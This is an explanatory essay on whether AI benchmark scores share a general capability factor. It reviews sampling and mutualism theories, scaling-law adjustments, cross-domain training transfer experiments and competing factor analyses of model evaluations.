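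Suppose there are 1,000 small skills. Models differ equally on all of them, and a high level of one skill implies nothing about the others. Each test draws on a random 600 skills, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 600. Two tests then have about 0.6 × 600 = 360 skills in common. Only the common skills make the scores vary together, so

r = skills in common ÷ skills per test = 360 ÷ 600 = 0.6.

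Every pair of tests therefore correlates at about 0.6. With equal correlations, the first component of twelve such tests explains (1 + 11 × 0.6) ÷ 12, or about 63%, of the variance. Each test would have to draw on 79% of the skills to produce the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found.

Thomson's model also reproduces the regular decline in Spearman's school table. If one test draws on a share p of the skills and another on a share q, they correlate at √(p × q), so √p and √q behave exactly like loadings on a common factor. Classics, with a loading of 0.96, would draw on 92% of the skills, and music, with a loading of 0.65, on 42%. The predicted correlation between them is 0.62, the same as under Spearman's theory. More data of the same kind could not decide between the two theories, because they predict the same correlations.

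The factor in this example is close to a model's total over all 1,000 skills. That total is a real property of the model and perhaps a useful one, but it doesn't cause any of the skills. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* goes further and describes the positive manifold in Thomson's model as essentially a measurement artifact, since tests that measured only what they were meant to measure would not correlate. It adds that such pure tests seem impossible to develop. This is plausible for AI benchmarks, since nearly all of them require a model to understand instructions and give an answer in the right form.

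Later psychologists proposed other mechanisms. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016), different tests draw on the same general executive processes, such as controlling attention, along with processes specific to one field. In the mutualism theory of van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out separate and become correlated as a person develops, because progress in one helps the others. A child who reads well, for instance, learns more from a mathematics textbook. Krakauer notes that under sampling, process overlap and mutualism, a limited form of the statistical factor exists but no single capacity underlies it.

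### Size, data and money

AI models could also have a general factor because something outside their abilities, most obviously their size, raises all their scores together. Adding parameters usually improves a model's scores on most tests, and people have no comparable design setting.

Training data is another possible cause of the general factor. Krakauer observes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores might correlate because of shared data and not because of a shared mechanism. But identical data could not explain why some models do better than others, so models must also differ in how much of the text they see or how much they learn from it. Web text mixes subjects, so a developer who adds more of it adds law, chemistry and computer code together.

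Spending could have the same effect even if every skill needed its own data. Suppose each developer divides its training budget equally among twelve unrelated skills. If budget size accounts for 79% of the variance in each score, and luck for the rest, then every pair of scores correlates at 0.79, as strongly as Zhu's benchmarks do on average. The common factor in these scores would be the size of the developer's budget. Release date could have a similar effect, although Krakauer finds that allowing for it weakens the first component without removing it.

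### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

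AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, but overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Burnham's main point is that benchmark scores look much the same in either case.

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to see what remains after the general component. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

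The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the later components looked like noise. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work (0.42 for The Agent Company, 0.35 for OSWorld), and negative weights to a video test (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham interpreted a high value as meaning that a model was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the component said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

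Many of the scores in this analysis are estimates. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, Burnham estimated one from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest. This tends to make models look more like their neighbours than they are, which could strengthen either component. It matters more for the second component, which was barely distinguishable from random data.

Burnham calls the second component only weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that skills transfer only partly. But any realistic version of the deep world would also allow one or two specialisms. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, since a company that could raise one general ability would have less need to buy practice tasks for each industry.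 Burnham replies that the companies could be buying these tasks and still getting excellent generalization from them.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it followed the general component, that would support the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which would make exceptions look more common than they are. The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come close to what Burnham has in mind, but only ten models took them.

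### Taking parameter count out of the scores

Kearns tried to separate size from ability with a much larger collection of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models until March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns used their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include evaluating logical formulas and recognising sarcasm. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaging 0.64.

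For each task, Kearns fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the scale of a model:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(α(ln n − β)).

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score a model would get by guessing. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but uses the logarithm of size in place of capability. Size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

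Size therefore explains a good part of the positive manifold, but three quarters of the average correlation remains after controlling for it. That remainder may not be general ability, because models of equal size can also differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which parameter count doesn't capture. Controlling for size may also remove some real capability, if larger models score higher because they are more capable. In Kearns's own theory, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, so a correlation between a factor and size doesn't by itself show that the factor is an artifact.

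Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. The argument compares factor models with five factors each. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Log model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns compared this with a new "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-curve. In the new model, the dominant factor split up, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

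But the split came almost entirely from the shape of the S-curve, not from adding size. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-curve and without size, and its three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor may still be there, since Kearns's factors can correlate with one another. Psychologists usually place g above a set of narrower factors precisely because those factors correlate. Adding size improved the two fit criteria that penalize complexity but worsened the measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations.

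Kearns also compared the new model with the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues (2024), which were meant to predict how models would do on complex tasks without training new ones. Ruan and colleagues took the first three principal components of 77 models' scores on 7 benchmarks as measures of capability. The first explained about 80% of the variance, and the three together explained 96.7%. Within a model family, such as Llama 3.1, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The slope and starting point differ between families, so some developers get more capability than others from the same computation. An S-curve then turns the capabilities into a predicted score on a new task.

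Principal component analysis has no separate term for what is peculiar to each benchmark, and Kearns expected this to make its predictions worse. The test left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. It then used the models in the bottom 80% on the omitted task to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the strongest models |
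|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, about the order of events in time, accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between the two averages. The bottom row is more informative. Parameter count predicts performance on a new task about three times worse than scores on other tasks do, so what the tasks share must be a good deal more than the number of parameters.

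Kearns accepts that a study of existing models can't establish causes. Finding out whether one ability lies behind many scores requires an experiment that changes a model and tracks which scores move. The tasks were also all multiple choice, which is a narrow format.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Several groups have done this by training a model in one field and testing it in others. If one ability lies behind all scores, and training on mathematics raises it, scores in every field should improve. If the abilities are unrelated, only mathematics scores should improve. Under Thomson's model, scores in other fields should improve, but by less than those in mathematics. For example, if training improved all 600 skills behind one test, a second test that also draws on 600 skills, 360 of them shared with the first, would rise by 60% as much.

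The most encouraging result for a general ability comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They gave Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had learned only to continue text, further training on mathematics problems alone. One version used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. That version's average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose on all eight tests outside mathematics, including from 29.7% to 40.6% on coding and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science.

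A second version was trained to imitate written solutions to the same problems, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It improved almost as much at mathematics, to 49.8%, but its coding score fell to 21.9% and its score on following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The two versions had similar mathematics scores but very different scores on other tasks, so improving at mathematics did not raise general skill by a fixed amount, and much of the difference came from the training method.

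In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model, with mathematics problems from the same source, and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The transfer was much less even. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight. On a test of tool use, for example, Qwen's score fell by 8.2 points while Gemma's rose by 9.3. However, Gemma is a weaker test of transfer because its mathematics scores barely improved, which left little improvement to transfer.

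The two studies also show how much such gains depend on the method of testing. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Huan and colleagues gave the Qwen model a score of 10.7% before training on mathematics, while Cheng and colleagues gave the same model 54.3%. Both groups measured about 65% after the training, so the gain was 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. A model that has only learned to continue text often fails to answer in the form the test requires, and almost any further training can correct that.

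Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one of four fields at a time by reinforcement learning. They then measured the gain on all four, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
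| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The mathematics column looks like the deep world, since training in any field helped. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training already included a great deal of mathematics, and that further training of any kind helped the model use it. The logic and puzzle columns look much more like the contingent world. Training in another field produced only 5% to 17% of the gain from training in the same field, far less than Thomson's model would predict for tests that correlate at 0.6 or 0.7. The comparison with Thomson's model is rough, because training need not improve every skill a test uses. The science column is hard to interpret. Its questions offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the model began at around 10% and reached only 20% after training on mathematics. Much of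 that gain may have come from learning to answer in the right format.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on two fields in succession, which comes close to testing mutualism. If abilities help one another grow, training in one field should make later training in another more effective. At least in this model, the earlier training helped in five of the twelve combinations and hurt in seven. The largest benefit was 2.5 points, for science after mathematics, and the largest harm was 7.6 points, for logic after science.

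The clearest evidence that a model can have one skill without another comes from *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026). The researchers trained models to imitate millions of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. Some models started from random parameters, with no earlier training on general text. The largest programming model of this kind, with 14 billion parameters, scored 51% on a hard programming benchmark and zero on mathematics. A model of the same size with full earlier training scored 60% on the programming benchmark. The corresponding mathematics model trained from random parameters scored 79% on a standard mathematics test and zero on programming.

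The versions with full earlier training also scored close to zero outside their own field, but this result is less convincing. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.5% on the mathematics test under lenient marking before it learned programming, and 0.1% afterwards. It may have lost its mathematical ability, or it may have started answering every question with a program. Hassid and colleagues also note that developers normally train on many fields together, and leave the effect of such mixtures to future work.

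Unrelated skills could come to look like one ability because of how developers respond to benchmarks. Someone publishes a hard benchmark, developers collect or generate similar training problems, and within a year or so the best models have mastered it. If every leading developer does this for every prominent benchmark, scores will rise together even if improving one skill does not improve any other.

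In these experiments, skills carry over unevenly between fields, and training in one field sometimes damages performance in another. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a theory that resembles Thomson's. In their account, a model has a library of reasoning strategies, and each task can be solved with some of them. Rewarding correct answers makes the model use successful strategies more often, which helps on other tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need the ones they displace. They found that the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's solutions to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics.

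All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the experiments mostly concern the later stages of training. A broad ability could still form earlier, while a model learns from general text. The model with no special training in mathematics still had a lenient score of 56.5% in the subject, which shows how much that first stage can provide.

### Whether the cause matters to users

Supporters of a capability index can reply that it doesn't depend on a single cause. Epoch AI bases its single scale on the fact that models rank in a similar order across benchmarks, which holds whether the reason is a general ability or a large budget. Either way, the index can show whether this year's models are better than last year's, or which of two models does better across a range of familiar tasks. Even in Thomson's model, the total number of skills someone has is worth knowing.

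The reply works as long as people use the index for models and tasks like those used to build it. It fails when they rely on a connection between skills that the index does not establish. A company that trains its model on mathematics to get better science results is assuming that one improvement will bring the other, and the experiments show that this depends on the model and the method. An evaluator who skips a test of an unusual skill because the model has a high index is making the same kind of assumption. The index would be a fair guide to that skill in the deep world, but in the contingent world the model has the skill only if its developer trained for it.

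The reply also fails if developers change their habits. If half of them built programming specialists and stopped funding work on other abilities, correlations between programming and other tests would weaken, and models with very different strengths would share the same index value. The programming model that Hassid and colleagues trained from random parameters is an extreme case. Anyone who estimated its mathematical ability from its programming score would be completely wrong.

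Forecasts also depend on why the scores rise together. If one ability drives them all, a breakthrough anywhere could raise the whole index. If they rise together only because developers work on every skill at once, then, as Burnham puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Burnham sees no limit in principle to that strategy, but the index would keep rising only while developers could afford the data and computation for all those skills.

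## How many dimensions the scores contain

Capability could be a profile, with a separate level for each of a few broad abilities such as reasoning, reading and following instructions, rather than one general ability or a thousand unrelated skills. Two models could then have the same index value and be good at different things. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Two models had almost the same rating there, 1,322 and 1,316, but their test results, broken down into eight skills, showed clearly different strengths.

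If capability is a profile of separate abilities, factor analysis of a varied set of tests should find several factors, and roughly the same ones each time. Published analyses have found different numbers of factors, including one, three and eight.

### Three factors, eight or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public suite of language-model tests. Most tasks that involve reading or summarising a passage loaded on a comprehension factor, and mathematics and pattern problems loaded on a reasoning factor. Four tests formed a language-modelling factor, three of which only require the model to predict the next piece of ordinary text. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, from everyday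 language understanding to graduate-level reasoning. Zhu kept only one factor in the newer data from Artificial Analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule, with a target of 85% of the variance | 8 |
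| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, Kaiser rule and scree plot | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from which models the studies included. Burnell and colleagues used 29 models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to systems from January 2023. Only eight had gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests instead of just continuing text. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. Nearly all current commercial models are instruction-tuned, so a table of their scores lacks the contrast between tuned and untuned models.

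The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04, and those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.26. Analysts usually want this measure of misfit to be below about 0.08. A Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same three factors, which suggests that they don't depend much on the statistical method, but it used the same 29 AI models.

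The number of factors depends just as much on the choice of tests. Zhu's tests do not include next-token prediction, so they could not have produced a language-modelling factor. The average correlation was 0.56 in the HELM data and 0.79 in Zhu's, so the HELM data leave more variance for further factors to explain.

The number of tests affects what counts as a factor. The Kaiser rule keeps a component if it explains at least as much variance as a single test, which is 8.3% of the total in a battery of 12 tests but 2.3% in a battery of 44. Zhu's second component explained 7.6% and failed. With the same share of a 44-test battery, it would have an eigenvalue of 3.3 and pass easily. The Kaiser threshold is very lenient for a table of 60 models and 44 tests, because random numbers in a table of that size would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3. In Krakauer's analysis of nine models and six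 benchmarks, the choice of rule decided whether the second component counted. Its eigenvalue was 1.49, enough for the Kaiser rule but not for parallel analysis, which required 1.92.

Analysts must also choose how to divide the shared variance among the factors. The correlations determine how much a set of factors explains together, but an analyst can rotate the factors, like the axes of a map, without changing the fit. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu points out that when the data contain a strong general factor, such a rotation spreads the general variance over all the factors, so no single factor can capture it. Some of the resulting factors explain little of the variance in any one test. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the test most closely tied to it.

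Maimon and colleagues checked that their factors were stable. Removing 30% of the models rotated the factor axes by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. Some skills merged when they used six or seven factors, and the extra factors were redundant when they used nine or ten. The eight skills therefore don't depend on a few particular models or tests. But a procedure can give consistent results without the number of skills it finds being a fact about the models, and Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not a unique "correct" resolution.

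The skill profiles made it possible to estimate a new model's results on 32 of the 44 tasks fairly accurately from its results on the other 12. But they were no help in predicting which models people prefer. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores.

### A general factor plus one for each benchmark

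A benchmark's total score cannot show whether its questions have something in common that other benchmarks lack. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models' answers to individual questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Kearns also got his data. The study covers more than 4,000 models and about 20,700 questions from six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks), the hardest level of MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories and puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects).

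Hardy and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides in advance which factors each question may depend on and then checks how well that structure reproduces the correlations. Fitting all the questions at once was not feasible, so they repeatedly drew a sample from each benchmark and combined the results. They compared six structures. In the table below, a lower RMSEA means a better fit to the correlations. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers that were not used in the fit. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

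| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

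The bifactor structure does well because it accounts for both the correlation between questions from different benchmarks and the stronger correlation between questions from the same benchmark. If every question has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's own factor, two questions from different benchmarks correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two from the same benchmark at 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65. A single factor with equal loadings would give every pair the same correlation, while six unrelated factors would give questions from different benchmarks no correlation.

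Allowing the benchmark factors to correlate improves the fit slightly but makes predictions much worse, a typical sign of overfitting. The structure in the third row fits equally well and predicts almost as well, so the evidence against it is weak. The single general factor is only a little worse, at 0.90.

To test whether the benchmark labels mattered, Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so part of their advantage comes simply from having more factors. Some pairs of questions, including pairs from different benchmarks, were also more strongly correlated than even the best structure predicted. Benchmark names are therefore not a reliable guide to which questions test the same ability.

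The benchmark factors behave differently from the general one. After controlling for who submitted a model and how its developers had trained it, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52 and changed the other five by between −0.08 and 0.13. Training on a chat format was associated with a gain of 1.82 on the factor for following instructions and a loss of 1.03 on the one for MuSR. Hardy and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off, but a benchmark factor measures only what remains after the general factor, so the loss means that models did worse on MuSR than their general level predicts. The training did not necessarily lower their MuSR scores.

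Their most practical result for choosing a model concerns rankings. Models' ranks on the general factor and on the original leaderboard correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% ranked in the top 10% on the general factor, but only one stayed in the top 1%. How one treats the benchmark factors and other influences barely changes the overall order but largely determines the order at the very top.

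### Knowledge, reasoning and the form of the answer

A name such as "reasoning" is justified for a factor or a benchmark only if tests with that name share something that other tests lack. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended on how models formatted their answers, then compared model rankings on the remaining 48.

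Rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. Among the capability concepts, only summarisation gave different rankings from the rest. The answers to individual questions led to the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted unseen answers twice, once from a single ability shared by both and once from a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better.

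| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| A knowledge test and a reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two tests of refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Two tests of over-refusal | 0.010 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

By this measure, a knowledge test and a reasoning test differ less than two reasoning tests do. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference, but refusal and over-refusal are an easy case. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, so models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, and a single ability can't represent opposite results. Two abilities that usually rise together would be much harder to tell apart.

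Sharing a scoring format mattered more to how closely two tests' scores correlated than sharing a concept. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, which used three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they divided the formats only into those graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. For example, most of the refusal benchmarks in the comparison require free answers, but a multiple-choice one produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests.

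This makes the Open LLM Leaderboard results harder to interpret. Each of its benchmarks has its own format and subject, so a factor specific to IFEval or MATH could reflect either. Similarly, in the HELM data, three of the four tests in the language-modelling factor measured how well a model predicts text, a format that no other test there used.

The tests may also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a bias test, asks about ambiguous social situations, and a model can answer wrongly because it falls back on stereotypes or because it reasons poorly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Three years earlier, Burnell and colleagues had found that BBQ had one of the highest loadings on their reasoning factor.

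None of this proves that knowledge and reasoning are one ability. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the general factor before comparing concepts. If all the tests share a large general factor, rankings will agree across concepts even where the smaller remainders differ. Hardy and colleagues did separate the general factor from the remainders, and found that the remainder for MMLU-Pro grew with model size while those for GPQA and BBH hardly did. Any profile of this kind has to be found in what remains after the general factor is removed.

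### Whether the general factor has weakened

The number of dimensions could also change as developers change their methods. Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked while companies were scaling up similar models, and weakened once they began to specialise and to build models that reason at length. Krakauer bases this on a separate analysis of four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) for each period.

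| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

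The last column corrects an arithmetic error. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4, but for the latest period Krakauer gives a second eigenvalue of 1.88 and says the first is 1.8 times as large, so these two alone add up to about 5.3. This appears to happen because the calculation divides by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when correlating them. That multiplies every eigenvalue by n ÷ (n − 1), an increase of 14% for eight models and 33% for four. The corrected values for the two middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42, match those in Krakauer's own appendix.

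The error inflates all the eigenvalues by the same proportion, so it does not affect their shares of the variance. Correcting it lowers the second eigenvalue below 1 in the earliest period, which removes the apparent second factor there, but the second eigenvalue stays above 1 in the latest period.

Four models are too few to establish a second factor. If two benchmarks are unrelated and their scores follow a bell curve, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely in a sample of four. With four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance by chance, close to the 64% that Krakauer found. Parallel analysis cannot help with so few models, and Krakauer accepts that the second factor only describes these four models.

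The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in one period and seven in the other. For a single pair of benchmarks, correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 in samples of that size differ by less than one standard error. An average over six pairs is only slightly steadier, because all six use the same few models. Adding GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark gives a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period.

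Krakauer says that models improving over time can't explain this fall because each period lasts only about six months, but the period with the high figure lasted thirteen. Scores on MATH rose by 34 percentage points a year in these data, so general improvement over thirteen months could have raised correlations considerably. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When scores bunch near the top of a test, correlations weaken even if the models have not become more specialised.

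Krakauer also infers specialisation from what remains after subtracting the first component from the scores of all 19 models with complete results. Seven of the ten correlations between these remainders are negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. Krakauer concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of others, but the method itself produces most of that average. The first component is nearly an equal-weighted sum of the five scores, so the five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and low ones must offset high ones. If the remainders had equal variance, their average correlation would have to be −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25. Only departures from that value are evidence about the models' abilities. The clearest are the correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which suggest that hard problems and routine ones require partly different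 skills.

### Adjusting for release date

Release date, like model size, can make benchmark scores correlate. An analyst can control for it by predicting each benchmark score from release date and analysing the residuals, much as Kearns did with size.

In Krakauer's 19 models, date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Adjusting for date lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore does not fully explain the general factor in these data.

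Zhu made the same adjustment to the 96 configurations. Before the adjustment, the first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of their common variance, and release date accounted for about half the variance in scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). Afterwards, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. Zhu had set a threshold of a 15-point fall in advance, and reports that the 14.9-point fall did not meet it.

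The uncertainty matters more than the distance to the threshold. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with either no effect of date or an effect twice as large as Zhu's estimate. The result also depends on how models are counted. With one row for each of 89 base models, the first factor began at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training computation, it fell by 16.5 points.

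Adjusting for date also removes some real gains in capability, because newer models come with better data and better training methods. The 59.6% therefore describes the extent to which models of about the same age differ along one dimension, which is the relevant figure for a buyer comparing this month's models. The 14.9 points that the adjustment removes include some of those real gains.

### One factor, but better predictions from three

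Zhu was mainly interested in the four benchmarks that imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional assignments), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) and τ³-Banking. If economic usefulness is a distinct ability, these four should form their own factor once the effect of date is removed. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so by the rule Zhu had set in advance, the four benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

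When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded most heavily on the same one, at between 0.50 and 1.01. (A loading can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) But a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on that factor at 0.82, and a knowledge test that penalises false statements loaded at 0.69, so the factor is at best a mixture of practical work and other things.

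Zhu then tested prediction by holding out one economic benchmark and dividing the models into five groups. Zhu used four groups to compute factors from the other eleven benchmarks and estimate how those factors relate to the held-out benchmark, then predicted the fifth group's scores on it. The factors contain no information about the fifth group because they were computed without it.

A plain average of the eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors predicted 81% and reduced the average squared error by about a sixth, from 0.225 to 0.188 (95% interval for the reduction: 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

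These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a score from a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same improvement. With two methods based on decision trees, squared errors were 0.23 and 0.18 higher for three factors than for the average. Tree methods repeatedly split the models into groups at some threshold, and with only 96 models they probably can't approximate a smooth weighted sum of three related quantities. They also predicted less accurately than the linear methods when given only the plain average, so Zhu has good reason to prefer the linear results. But the plan had not specified a method, and the advantage of three factors depends on which one is used.

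Using three factors also reduced the error for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the four economic ones. Each time Zhu predicted an economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Testing whether the four contain information that academic tests lack would require hiding all of them at once, which Zhu did not do.

It is less certain that the improvement comes from having more than one dimension. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, whereas a regression on three factors can give more weight to the less noisy tests, which would help even if there were only one ability. A single factor is the natural comparison because it also weights the tests unequally, but Zhu's first factor predicted only 11% of the variance. A factor that captured general capability should do about as well as the average. Zhu notes that the direction of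 the leading factor is poorly determined in these data, which is also a reason for caution about the fall from 74.5% to 59.6%. This problem does not affect the 79.4% for the first principal component.

Even so, several factors can predict scores better than one in data where a factor analysis finds only one. Suppose that twelve tests all have a loading of 0.85 on a general ability, and that four of them also have a loading of 0.3 on a second ability. The second eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is then 0.46, far below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required in Zhu's data, so an analyst would keep one factor. But someone who knew both abilities exactly could predict one of those four tests with a squared error of 0.19, about a third less than the 0.28 from the general ability alone.

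Zhu attributes the difference between the two results partly to the small sample. More models would lower the threshold for a second factor, but only towards 1, and the second eigenvalue of 0.91 would still be below it. A bigger reason for the difference is that parallel analysis only counts factors above a minimum size, while a smaller factor can still improve predictions if the data are sufficient to estimate it.

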